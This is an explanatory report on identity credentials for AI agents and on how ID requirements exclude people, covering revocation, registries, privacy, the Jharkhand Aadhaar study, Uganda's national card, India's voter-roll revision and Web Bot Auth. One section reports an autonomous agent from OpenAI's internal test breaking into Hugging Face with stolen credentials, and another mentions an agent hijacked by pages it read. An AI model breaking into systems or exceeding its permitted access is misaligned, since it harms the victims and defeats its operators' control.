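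If the bakery's manager then cancels copy 12's permission, the sub-agent and any agent to which it has passed part of the job may still be able to order flour until their own tokens expire. The supplier could prevent this by checking every step of the delegation against an up-to-date list, but it would need to get the list from an issuer that may belong to a different organisation.

South points to two standards that could help. The Shared Signals Framework lets services send each other security alerts almost immediately, and OpenID Provider Commands lets a login provider send a service a command to end a user's session. Both work only with services that have adopted them. South also warns that cancelling a compromised agent's token is not enough, because the agent may still be registered and on other services' access lists. Its owner should also delete the agent's identity from every connected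 system.

The Dominican ruling took nationality from people because their parents or even grandparents had been undocumented migrants, and parents who lost their papers could not register their own children. Its effects spread much more easily than a cancellation does among AI agents, where a permission can outlast the cancellation that should have ended it.

### Tracing an agent to a responsible party

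Revocation limits further harm, but the victim of an incident also needs to find out who is responsible. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It had more than 17,000 records of the attack but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know which model was behind the agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in during an internal test, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the two companies' separate investigations had found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account.

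Hugging Face's records helped it work out what the agent had done, but whose agent it was became clear when OpenAI compared its own evidence with Hugging Face's. Hadfield and colleagues warn that this may not happen next time. A malicious operator would try to cover its tracks, and an agent without a principal might run on computers that nobody watches closely. Investigators could use their proposed registry to trace an agent that presents an identifier, but an intruder would be unlikely to present its own. The registry might still help if agents had to show an identifier to rent AI chips, as Hadfield and colleagues suggest, because investigators could then ask the chips' owner who had rented them.

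A registry would be more useful in an ordinary dispute, such as an unpaid bill for flour, because the supplier would already have the agent's identifier. The supplier's logs would also help if the agent's token named both the manager and the agent, as South recommends.

But the principal may not be to blame. If the supplier used the registry to trace the hijacked copy 700, it would find the bakery, which is also a victim. To find the attacker, the bakery would need its own record of the pages the agent had read. The registry identifies someone accountable for the agent, which may be enough to settle a bill but not to establish who committed a crime.

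### What an agent's activity reveals about its user

Linking an agent's actions makes the agent easier to trace, but also exposes the person who uses it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Heather Flanagan (2026) accepts that working out who is liable is perhaps the best reason to identify agents. But Flanagan worries that a record of what an agent did may reveal much more than a browsing history does. If a woman visits several airlines' websites, an observer learns that she may be planning a trip. Her instructions to an agent might reveal a medical condition, her budget and her wish to attend a job interview without her employer finding out.

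No single company needs to know all this. The airline needs to know about her medical condition if it affects her seat, and the payment service needs to know the price. The danger is that someone could combine what each company knows. South points out that audit records carry the same risk, because the information that lets an investigator follow an agent between services would also let someone build a detailed profile of its user.

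Hadfield and colleagues propose pairwise identifiers, which differ from one service to the next. These would make it harder for the airline and the hotel to link their records, though they might still do so using a name or card number. The registry, however, could link all the identifiers to the woman. If every service checked with the registry before dealing with her agent, the registry would also have a record of which services the agent approached and when. Hadfield's off-switch would work best with frequent checks, which would make this record more complete. A revocation list reveals less, because a verifier can download the whole list without asking about a particular agent.

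Hadfield and colleagues propose limiting what registries collect and leaving sensitive data with a neutral party. This would help against curious staff and data brokers. Rwanda's history suggests that these safeguards are weaker against a government that changes the law, because the neutral party would still have the data. Anonymous credentials, which prevent separate uses from being linked, would avoid creating some of this data.

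Flanagan also questions whether services need to identify the user at all. A hotel has to know that an agent is allowed to make a booking and that someone will pay, but it can check both without learning who instructed the agent. Tracing is easier to justify for a large bank transfer than for a search for affordable housing, where the record would mostly reveal that someone is short of money.

### When a cancellation is a mistake

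A mistaken cancellation mainly harms the principal and anyone who depends on the agent's work. If a registry confuses two identifiers and cancels the bakery's, the bakery may run out of flour. A disabled person who uses an agent to navigate websites may lose access to several services at once. A website that stops accepting a platform's shared key because of one dishonest customer may shut out all of that platform's other customers.

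Deguis had a court case, but most people affected by the Dominican ruling had no hearing before it. She learned of the problem only when she applied for a card. An agent's principal could find out in much the same way, when a supplier's server rejects an order. The error message might come from the supplier even though the registry made the mistake.

None of the proposals gives the principal a clear right to notice or a hearing. Hadfield says when a government might cancel a registration but not how the owner could contest the decision. Hadfield and colleagues require due process before anyone discloses the principal's data, but they don't extend it to cancelling the agent's identifier. A bakery could therefore have better protection against having its name revealed than against having its agent shut down. South wants the deletion of a compromised agent to be permanent and to reach every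 connected system, so deleting the wrong agent would be very hard to undo.

Giving notice before every cancellation would give thieves extra time to use stolen documents. In similar cases, the law already allows officials to act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts immediately suspend the licence of a driver who refused a breath test, partly because the driver could get a hearing straight away.

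A registry could follow the same order. It could suspend an agent at once, tell the principal why, and delete the agent's identity only after the principal has had a chance to respond. If the suspension turned out to be a mistake, the registry would have to notify every service it had warned, through the same channels. In the meantime, the principal would need another way to get urgent things done, such as a phone number that a person answers.

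## How identity requirements exclude people: the measured evidence

Passport offices can count the applications they refuse, but nobody lists the people who never applied, and clinics rarely record the patients they turn away for lacking a card. Researchers have therefore had to measure exclusion through household surveys, experiments and comparisons of official lists. Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand, which introduced fingerprint checks for food rations in a random order so that economists could study the effects.

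### Four ways to be excluded

A woman entitled to a service can lose it in four ways. She may never have enrolled, because the office requires papers she lacks. She may have enrolled with wrong data, such as a birth year that makes her seem too young for a pension. She may fail the check even though her document is valid and her data correct, because the scanner can't read her fingerprints or the network is down. Finally, cost or fear may deter her from applying at all, as happened with the Soviet citizens who kept away from the passport office.

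These failures are detected in different ways. Surveys can find people who never enrolled and people who gave up, but the two groups overlap because a woman who gives up when she can't afford the bus fare to the office also stays unenrolled. Wrong data is discovered when someone compares two records or when a claim fails. Scanner logs record rejections, but they don't show whether the person rejected was an impostor or the rightful holder, and they miss most of the people a government excludes.

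### People without official identification

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The number was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Eichholtzer still gave the figure as 800 million in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (March 2026).

Over half of these people are children whose births nobody registered. Few of them need to open a bank account yet, so the total overstates how many people a new requirement would turn away immediately. But when they grow up, an identity office may well ask them for a birth certificate.

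In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults now have an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is around 80%, up from 72% in 2017, and in nine countries there it is below 70%. In that region, 412 million people have no ID, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). Women are less likely than men to have an ID in several countries, and the gap is widest in Niger, at more than 20 percentage points.

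Women's World Banking also looked at why women have no ID, using surveys from seven countries with large gaps. Respondents could give several reasons:

| Reason | Share of women without ID |
|---|---|
| The office is too far away | 47% |
| They lack the necessary documents | 42% |
| It costs too much | 35% |
| They have another government document, such as a voter card | 27% |
| They are uncomfortable giving personal information | 23% |
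| They see no need for one | 20% |

The second reason is often circular, because the missing papers may themselves require an ID. Newcomers to Soviet cities faced the same problem. The fourth and sixth reasons show that some women manage well enough without an ID, but only until a service they use starts to require one. About 155 countries already require ID to register a mobile phone number, and about 41% of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

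A much larger group has an ID that works only in person. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID for online transactions in 2024.

### The experiment in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. By law, these households can buy five kilos per person each month. Private dealers run many of the shops, and a dealer can steal grain by recording a sale that never took place or by giving customers less than they are due. The dealer can then sell the stolen grain on the open market at a much higher price.

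The government wanted to stop this with Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a resident's fingerprints, irises and photograph. A member of the household would put a finger on a reader in the shop, and the reader would compare the print with the national database. The dealer could then no longer invent a customer, and nobody could collect rations on a second card under a false name.

Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the Jharkhand government to test this. In the state, 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries had not yet switched to the new system. A lottery picked 87 to start first, while the other 45 carried on as before. Because chance decided who went first, any later difference between the two groups was probably due to the readers. The economists measured leakage, which is the difference between the grain sent to the shops, according to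 official records, and the grain households said in interviews that they had received.

The fingerprint readers alone did not reduce leakage. They could show who came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer handed over. A dealer could ask a customer to scan her finger for 25 kilos and give her 23. The government also kept sending each shop about as much grain as before, whatever the readers recorded.

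Customers' costs of collecting their food, including fares and lost working time, rose by about 17%, partly because they made more wasted trips. The average household still received roughly as much grain as before. But just under a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began, and the value of what these households received fell by about 10%.

In July 2017 the state began using the data to decide how much grain to send, a step known as reconciliation. Suppose a shop received 1,000 kilos and its reader recorded sales of 800. The shop should have had 200 kilos left, so the state would send only 800 the next month. If the dealer had sold the 200 kilos illegally, there would not be enough for everyone. An honest dealer who had served customers without a scan would also run short.

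The state's shipments dropped sharply. Most of the drop reduced leakage, but the economists estimated that between a fifth and a third of it reduced what households received. Dealers passed part of the loss on to their customers. The state suspended the deductions after a few months.

In the published version of *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) conclude that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The figure includes people who lost their rations only temporarily.

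The evidence on reconciliation is weaker than the evidence on the readers. A lottery decided where the readers came first, but reconciliation began everywhere at once, so its effects have to be judged mainly by comparing the months before and after. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi objected that public summaries gave the impression that the study showed experimentally that biometric checks had reduced leakage, when it "does nothing of the sort". In a response under the same title, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defended both their methods and the finding that reconciliation reduced leakage. The objection is right about the experiment itself, but leakage fell just when the state cut its shipments, and it is hard to think of another cause.

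Biometric checks have worked better elsewhere. *Building State Capacity* (2016) reports an earlier experiment by the same three economists, on smartcards for wages and pensions in 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh with 19 million people. Wage payments became faster and less corrupt, and access to the programmes did not suffer. Officials there kept paying people who had no card, whereas in Jharkhand a household without a linked number risked losing its food.

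### What household surveys found

Other researchers had already reported problems in Jharkhand. Fingerprint checks became compulsory in Ranchi district in August 2016. The development economist Jean Drèze analysed government data and found that cardholders there then received only 49% of their entitlement, according to Scroll.in. Some of these early problems came from new machines and inexperienced dealers, but Khalid showed in *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand* that a significant share of cardholders still could not buy their rations a year later.

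In June 2017 Drèze, the economist Reetika Khera and a group of students surveyed about 900 households in 32 villages. Households were more likely to have gone without rations where the check was compulsory, and widows and elderly people had particular trouble. Dealers kept giving people less than they were owed, whether or not the village had the compulsory check. Drèze and his co-authors called the result "pain without gain", and the randomised study later confirmed it for the fingerprint readers alone. The survey is weaker evidence of cause because the villages that got the checks weren't chosen at random, but it showed how people lost their food.

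Drèze explained in The Wire's *Aadhaar Based PDS Means Denial of Rations for Many, Jharkhand Study Shows* that the readers didn't recognise some customers' fingerprints, even though they were properly enrolled. Others had never enrolled. The Wire reported that more than 90% of people in Jharkhand were in the system, but those missing from it were often the ones who most needed rations, such as disabled people and elderly people living alone. A failed scan is also more serious for someone who lives alone, such as a widow with worn fingers, because nobody else in the household can try the reader.

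Officials also tended to count every cancelled record as a fraud they had stopped. In September 2017 the Jharkhand government announced that Aadhaar had helped it remove 300,000 "fake" pensioners from its list. Two months earlier, at a meeting of the state's rural development department, several officials had admitted to a general practice of cancelling job cards that weren't linked to Aadhaar in order to reach a target of linking 100% of the cards, according to The Wire's *Is Jharkhand Really Showing the Aadhaar Way to Success in New India*. One villager, Sukhni Devi, lost her place on the family's job card while she was working on a public project and was still waiting for her wages months later. Removing her still helped the department towards its target. Numbers of cancelled records are therefore poor evidence of fraud unless someone checks a sample of them in person.

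### How small error rates add up

A household that buys rations every month goes through 12 checks a year, so an error rate that looks harmless for one visit can affect many people over time. Suppose a share u of the population has no document, and each check wrongly rejects a share f of the people who do have one. Someone with a document passes one check with probability 1 − f and passes k independent checks with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one rejection is whatever remains. Adding the people without a document, whom every check turns away, gives:

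share refused at least once = u + (1 − u)(1 − (1 − f)^k)

If 5% of people have no document, the scanner wrongly rejects 2%, and there are 12 checks, the calculation runs as follows:

0.98^12 ≈ 0.785

1 − 0.785 = 0.215

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.215 ≈ 0.25

About a quarter of the population is refused at least once in the year. For a single check, the figure would be 6.9%.

The formula assumes that each failure happens by chance, like a dropped connection. But worn fingerprints make the same people fail every month. In the extreme case, 2% of those with a document always fail and the rest never do. The share refused at least once is then u + (1 − u)f, or 6.9%, however many checks there are. That share is much lower, but everyone in it gets nothing all year.

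The table applies both assumptions to a town of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have no document. In the middle row, half of the wrongful rejections happen to people who always fail and the other half occur by chance.

| Who fails the scan | Refused at least once | Refused all 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Different people each month | 255 | 50 |
| Half and half | 167 | 60 |
| The same people every month | 69 | 69 |

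In all three cases, the scanner's log would show about 228 wrongful rejections over the year, or 2% of scans. Random failures would be spread over some 205 people with documents, most of whom would lose one trip, but if the same people always fail, all 228 rejections fall on 19 people. Officials can tell these cases apart only by following individual customers from month to month.

If failures are random, a second scan reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.04%, and only about five of the 950 people with documents would be refused during the year. A second scan doesn't help someone whose fingerprints the reader can never recognise. Real systems have both kinds of failure, which fits the findings from Jharkhand, where many people made an extra trip and a smaller group lost a good part of their food.

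### Uganda's national card

In Uganda, the first term of the formula, u, matters far more than the scanner. The government launched a national identity card, the *Ndaga Muntu*, in 2014. A 2015 act requires institutions that provide public services to ask for the card or its number, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*. Global Press Journal reports that Ugandans previously relied on voter cards, driving permits, baptismal cards and other papers.

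*Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 report by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) and two Ugandan organisations, estimated that up to a third of adults had no card. In more recent World Bank data, the share with ID is also below 70%. If u is 30%, even a perfect scanner would turn away 30% of adults. With the same 2% error rate and 12 checks as before, the share refused at least once rises to about 45%, but two-thirds of those people never had a card, so better scanners would do little for them.

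Since 2019, patients have had to show the card at public health centres. CHRGJ (2021) describes health workers chasing away women without one, including pregnant women. The report draws on about 450 interviews and focuses on women and older people. It shows how the rule excludes patients but doesn't give a national count.

The card also became a requirement for the Senior Citizens' Grant, a cash payment for people aged 80 and over. CHRGJ found that at least 50,000 of the 200,000 eligible people could not get it. Many had fingerprints worn down by years of manual work. Officials told one woman that the system could not photograph her because of her grey hair. The Observer reports that some older people also had trouble recalling the personal details that registration requires, which can leave them with no record or a wrong one.

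Later figures suggest that the problem may be larger. The Observer reported that only 17.6% of people aged 80 and over in the 2024 census had received the grant. The earlier estimate implied that up to three-quarters of those eligible could be receiving it, which is hard to reconcile with the census figure. Missing cards probably don't explain the whole gap, since people can also miss out because the programme is short of money or because they haven't been told about it.

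Cost kept some people from registering. An elderly woman near Kampala, who spoke only Luganda, told Global Press Journal that an official had offered to help her for 5,000 shillings, about $1.40. She didn't have the money. Officials later came to her home and took her details, but she still had no card.

The Ugandan government's main argument for the card was security. Christiaan van Veen, who co-wrote the report, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that senior military figures led the project and presented it to parliament as a way of knowing where every Ugandan was. A national register can also help a pension office confirm that a claimant is alive and old enough. Neither purpose explains why a nurse should turn away a woman in labour, whose need for care is obvious without a card. After the report, the identity authority kept the requirement but promised to inform people by text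 message and to send out mobile teams that would give priority to elderly and disabled people. Campaigners have since challenged the system in court.

### India's voter-roll revision

Most people in Uganda's figures lacked a document. India's Election Commission created a different problem in 2025 when it asked people already on the electoral roll to prove again that they belonged on it. This Special Intensive Revision (SIR) began in Bihar that June and spread to most of the country. A third phase, which started in May 2026, covered 367 million voters in 16 states and three territories, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Mother of Democracy* (2026).

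In an ordinary annual revision, voters stay on the roll unless officials find a reason to remove them. Under the SIR, they had to fill in a new form and show their eligibility against older rolls. If they did not return the form, the commission left them off the draft roll without notifying them individually, and they had to apply again, with documents, as if for the first time.

The commission's stated aim was to include every eligible citizen and nobody else. Indian voter rolls contained many people who had died or moved, and some who were listed twice. These entries make it easier for someone to vote in another person's name. Singh's *The Law Is on ECI's Side* defends the revision as a lawful correction of the list.

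Diagram Chasing's *State of the SIR*, an independent project that digitises the published rolls, had data from 31 states and territories by 4 December 2026. The draft rolls for those places left off 133.9 million people. Officials recorded 71.5% of them as moved or absent, 20.9% as dead and 7.6% as duplicates.

Final rolls were out in 24 of these places. Their drafts had left off 88.7 million people. Before the final version, officials removed another 10 million and added 22.2 million, so the rolls shrank by 76.4 million, or 10.7%. The additions included new voters, so at most about a quarter of the people left off the drafts returned to the roll.

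The fall varied by state. Karnataka's roll fell 18%, from 55.4 million to 45.5 million, according to Hindustan Times' *9.97 million names deleted in Karnataka final electoral roll after SIR revision* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Voter Count Falls 12.2% After SIR In Five Poll-Bound States* (2026) reports that the number of voters fell by 12.2% across five states with elections due in 2027, and that Uttar Pradesh alone lost 20.4 million.

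These totals don't show how many people were wrongly removed. A revision is meant to remove the dead, and the commission recorded about 28 million people as dead. People who have moved should come off the roll at their old address, but most of them are still entitled to vote somewhere. The "moved or absent" category, which contains 95.7 million people, also includes people who were out when an official called. The published reasons don't show how many people in this category are entitled to be on a roll.

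The removals of duplicates look more doubtful. Diagram Chasing searched for the second entries of 8.56 million people whom officials in 28 states had removed as duplicates, and found no match elsewhere in the same state for 76% of them. This suggests that officials applied the label too freely, though some of these people may have had an entry in another state or under a different spelling. Officials also missed real duplicates, since at least 86,827 voter IDs still appeared in two constituencies on the final rolls.

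Women were more likely than men to be missing from the drafts (14.9% against 13.3%). In the typical state, officials left off women listed under a father's name at 1.9 times the rate of those listed under a husband's. One likely reason is that many women move and change their recorded details when they marry, which makes them harder to find at an old address or match with an old roll. The number of transgender voters on the final rolls fell by 25%, more than twice the overall decline.

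In Delhi the draft roll left off 4,756,722 people, almost a third of the electorate, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to hear plea on October 28 against ECI move* (2026). The roll had already shrunk by about 1.1 million between January 2025 and June 2026, before the revision started there. At least 15 residents told reporters that they had not known about these deletions (Hindustan Times, *Nearly 1.1mn Delhi voters’ names deleted from January 2025 to June 2026*, 2026). They were no longer on the roll, so they did not receive the revision form, and they too had to register again.

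India's Supreme Court has allowed the revision while questioning how the commission carries it out. In August 2025 it ordered the commission to publish the names of about 6.5 million people missing from Bihar's draft roll, with the reasons for their omission. The next month it told the commission to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. Bihar's final roll still had 4.7 million fewer names than the roll before the revision.

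In May 2026 the court upheld the Bihar revision. It held that the constitution gave the commission the power to conduct the revision, that the aim was to protect the integrity of elections, and that the revision was not a disguised citizenship register, according to *SC closes TN voter roll revision case after Bihar judgment* (2026). In July it closed a similar case from Tamil Nadu based on that judgment. In *Yes SIR, no voters*, Anand objects that the court decided whether the revision was legal without seriously considering what it meant for democracy.

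Since the judgment, Form 6, the application for new voters, has gained a new declaration, which the commission claimed the court had approved. According to Jain (2026), in *New Form 6 Wasn't There When Bihar SIR Judgment Was Delivered*, the judges said in October that the new form had not existed when they gave their judgment and that they had neither approved nor disapproved it.

On 28 October the court asked why people who were already on Delhi's 2026 roll should have to use that form. It told the commission to find a way to reach the missing voters and suggested publishing a list of them. It also advised accepting late forms from the original exercise, according to The Hitavada's *SC asks EC to address concerns over Delhi SIR* (2026). The commission said it would consider this. A week later, the petitioners complained that it was still telling these voters to file Form 6. The chief justice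 replied that people need not worry while the court was hearing the case, according to Shrivastava's *Delhi SIR* (2026). In a separate case from Kerala, the court told the commission on 30 October to consider notices about deletions when people alerted it to them, and gave it four weeks to respond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Consider notices on voter deletions when alerted’* (2026).

The court has also tried to keep people who are removed from the electoral roll from losing other services. In August 2026 the judges said that removal does not by itself take away a person's other rights as a citizen (Jain, 2026, *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss*). A ration office that follows this ruling cannot refuse a family food merely because the commission has removed their names.

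## Who would be shut out by credentials for AI agents

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its shop. People who tried to buy something through Muse saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse and that Meta had declined.

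Muse itself was not harmed. Its users lost a convenience, but they could still shop on Amazon's website by hand. The disabled veteran in Kharkiv had no such fallback, because officials had refused a Soviet passport to the man himself, and he could not stay in the city without one.

A principal whose agent is turned away can try another agent or do the job herself, but either may be a poor substitute. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the US digital rights group filed with a court in April. A customer who switches to Rufus can no longer compare prices with other shops. The principal can't do the job herself if she needs help to use the website, if the site mistakes her for a bot too, or if the job is too big for one person, such as checking ten thousand prices.

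Some philosophers think AI systems may come to have interests of their own, in which case shutting out an agent could harm the agent itself. There is no agreed test for such interests, and the law does not recognise them, so the harm that can be shown today is to people. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal personhood and that their identity comes from a person or organisation.

Most credentials for agents are still proposals, so few people have been turned away for lacking one. Some of the exclusions described here have already happened, some follow from published rules, and several are predictions.

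### People who cannot become principals

A scheme that traces agents to their principals must establish who those principals are. Hadfield and colleagues' registry, for instance, would accept an agent only if a legal person agreed to be on file for it. An online registry would probably ask for a photograph of an official document and perhaps a short video of the applicant's face. More than 800 million people have no such document, and far more have one they can use only in person. Others would be rejected because software could not match their face to an old photograph, or because two documents spelled their name differently.

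These refusals are predictions, but ID rules already keep many people from buying a SIM card, and rules for agents could exclude people in the same way. Few people without papers use AI agents today, so an early rule would affect few of them. More would be affected if clinics and benefit offices came to expect people to apply through agents.

Someone who fails the check might ask a relative to register the agent instead. The registry would then name the wrong person, and the relative would have to answer for whatever the agent did. People with nobody willing to take that risk would be left out.

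An issuer can also refuse all residents of a country, however good their papers are. It may have to obey sanctions, or it may decide that learning to check that country's documents isn't worthwhile. In July 2019 GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. It restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after the US government gave it a licence. Those were ordinary accounts, and a similar refusal of agent credentials is still a prediction. But the example is closely related, because Cloudflare names GitHub as a place where people could keep their lists of trusted agents. A registry in another country might accept developers whom an American one refused, but websites elsewhere would not have to recognise it.

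### Agents that people run themselves

Suppose a woman runs an agent on her own computer because she doesn't want a company to see her medical questions. The agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No platform signs the agent's requests, so she has to sign them herself.

Web Bot Auth, the method for signing an agent's requests, doesn't prevent this, because the signature doesn't depend on the model. But she needs a domain name and somewhere to publish her public key. A programmer could arrange that cheaply in an afternoon. Most people could not and would have to move to a commercial platform, which would put medical questions like hers on a company's servers. The key directory is a documented requirement, but it is a prediction that websites will turn away people who don't have one.

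A registry that asked about the model would create a harder problem. If she had retrained the model to suit her needs, the file's hash would no longer match the one its developer signed, and she would have no test results for the new version. The registry would have no way to check her description of the model, even if it was honest.

### Small developers

A developer who offers an agent to the public can usually get a domain name and a key, but may lack a reputation. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, complained that Cloudflare's programme for recognised bots required an application and a minimum volume of traffic, and that it dropped bots that became inactive. New and niche agents would therefore start at a disadvantage. The traffic minimum was a documented rule, but Cloudflare's current rules no longer mention it. Website operators can still prefer developers they recognise,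 whatever Cloudflare's rules are.

Small developers have also faced legal threats from large sites. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the makers of Friendly Social Browser, which let people change how Facebook looked to them. EFF cites the letter as an example of how anti-hacking laws can deter such tools. The dispute didn't involve a credential, so it shows only that a large site may object to software its users have chosen.

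### Disabled people who rely on automated tools

EFF warned that if websites could invoke anti-hacking law against any tool they disliked, they could forbid screen readers and other accessibility features. That prediction was about a court case and may not apply to credentials. A screen reader normally reads aloud a page that the browser has already loaded. It sends no requests of its own, so a rule that bots must sign their requests would not affect it.

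An agent that navigates a site and fills in forms is at greater risk of being blocked. A blind man might use one because a clinic's booking form is labelled so badly that he can't complete it with his screen reader. If the clinic's site then refuses unsigned agents, he loses his way around the bad form. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, reports that some people in the standards debate fear this outcome for both accessibility tools and agents. Neither Nottingham nor EFF describes a disabled person who lost access because an agent had no signature. The harm would be serious if it happened, because the man had already been unable to book without the agent.

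### Researchers, journalists and archivists

Some research works only if a website's operator doesn't know that the user is a researcher. EFF describes how reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription. They found that Amazon's ranking of products by price hid the best deals from many customers. In another study, economists used automated browsers to send booking inquiries to Airbnb hosts. Guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

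A credential could spoil such a test even if every site granted one. Nottingham notes that some sites want to show bots different content from what people see, for example by leaving out prices. The evidence is anecdotal, and it is hard to establish how often this happens. But an auditor whose software identified itself as a bot might receive a page that no customer sees. Journalists also have reason not to reveal which pages they are reading, either to the company they are investigating or to a registry that the company could ask.

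Archivists' crawlers, by contrast, have long identified themselves, but they still need permission. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old copies of web pages, to little more than Reddit's home page. The Archive was well known and was not hiding anything, so a better credential would not have helped. EFF predicts that sites that admit only approved crawlers will start to charge them, and that archivists, researchers and startups will be unable to pay.

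### People mistaken for bots

The most common refusals already happen to people. *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era* (Jackson, 2026), written for the browser maker Mozilla, describes people running into endless CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from software) and demands to log in. Jackson blames aggressive countermeasures by websites that face more and more abusive bots. These obstacles have been observed, but Jackson does not count them.

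Some people are shut out because they share an internet address with a bot. When requests overwhelm a site, it most often blocks the addresses they come from. Nottingham points out that this also blocks everyone else who uses those addresses, possibly long after the bot has gone, and gives them little idea of why they were blocked or what to do about it.

A low error rate doesn't prevent this from becoming a regular nuisance. Suppose that bot checks wrongly stop 1% of visits by people, and that a woman opens 20 websites a day. If the errors are random, the chance that at least one site stops her is:

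1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

She would have trouble on almost one day in five. If the errors come from a shared address, she might have trouble every day while her neighbour has none, as happened with worn fingerprints in Jharkhand.

Credentials for agents might reduce these errors, because a site would no longer need to guess about agents that sign their requests. They could also cause more errors, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests, and a site that became suspicious of all unsigned visitors would suspect nearly every human visitor.

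### The dispute over Web Bot Auth

The debate about openness has mostly been about Web Bot Auth because it is the most developed method for identifying agents to websites. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group is chartered to standardise ways for automated visitors to prove who operates them. The group must consider the burden on bots and websites and avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Its charter also calls for a document on operating the system that addresses effects on the openness of the web. The target date for that document is August 2026, four months after the target for the technical specification.

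The group's charter excludes several of the questions that worry critics. The group may not track or assign bots' reputations, or work on telling unsigned bots from people. These limits stop an engineering body from deciding which bots deserve access, but they leave that decision to websites and the companies that protect them, and the charter provides no way to hold either accountable.

Nottingham wrote the April 2026 draft to clarify what the group was disagreeing about, and it takes no side on which uses the group should address. It describes a fear that signatures will start out optional but become required for every bot. New bots would then find it harder to get started, and some markets could depend on a few large firms. Critics also think finer control over bots gives websites too much power over how people read their pages. Nottingham adds that some bots are powerful too, so limits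 on bots do not always favour the stronger party.

The same draft explains why a small bot might want a signature. Sites now judge most bots by their internet address, and a small operator usually rents its addresses from a hosting company. If the company changes the bot's address, the bot loses its reputation. If the bot shares an address with a badly behaved program, sites may block both. A large search engine avoids these problems because it has its own addresses. A signature would let the small bot keep its reputation when its address changed, and would protect it from impostors who use its name.

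Whether a site needs to know who operates a bot depends on what the site is trying to prevent. Nottingham finds that a site doesn't need to know the operator to deal with a flood of requests, because it can respond to the behaviour alone. It does need to know if it wants to admit only the bots on a list. EFF drew a similar distinction in June 2026. It accepted that bots that strain servers were a real problem for websites, and called protection against them a positive goal, but it objected to identification that would let a site shut out whomever it liked, including competitors, dissidents and anyone who had not paid.

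EFF's account of how the web might close is plausible, but it is a forecast. Websites can already block bots by address and charge for access. Signatures would make it easier to do both accurately, so sites would stop blocking some bots by mistake and would catch others they now miss.

In October 2025, Cloudflare engineers argued that a small website has no practical way to find the public keys of the next thousand bots, let alone the next million, and that lists anyone can write and share would solve this without tying the site to one company. They also described a mild way of using signatures, in which a site lets everyone in by default and slows down or contacts an operator that sends too many requests. Amazon's cloud division planned to give each customer of its agent platform a separate key, so that a site could block a dishonest customer without blocking the honest ones.

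Cloudflare's own product no longer follows the mild version, because its default settings block unverified bots and, on some pages of newer sites, agents too. These documented defaults support EFF's forecast more than any argument about what the standard might lead to.

The working group has not settled on identifying every bot. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (IETF, 2026), an individual draft from July 2026, warns that doing so could harm the open web and offers an alternative that would not reveal which bot was making a request. The group planned to spend 40 minutes on each approach at its meeting that month, according to the agenda (IETF, 2026).

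### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

A setting that thousands of websites share matters much more than a rule on one website. Hogg and Hwang (2025) raised this concern in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, when Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default. Traditionally, each site set its own rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Cloudflare offered owners a single switch that blocked every crawler on a list that it alone kept and updated. Hogg and Hwang feared that a crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might be added to the list. Cloudflare also planned to handle payments from AI companies to websites, which would give it an interest in how many crawlers had to pay.

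Hogg and Hwang put Cloudflare's share of the market for bot protection software at over 82%, but later write that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots. The second statement cannot be right, because by their own account only about 20% of websites use Cloudflare at all. Losing access to a fifth of the web would still hurt a new crawler badly. They do not report any case in which Cloudflare listed a competitor unfairly, so the conflict of interest is a reason for oversight but not evidence of abuse.

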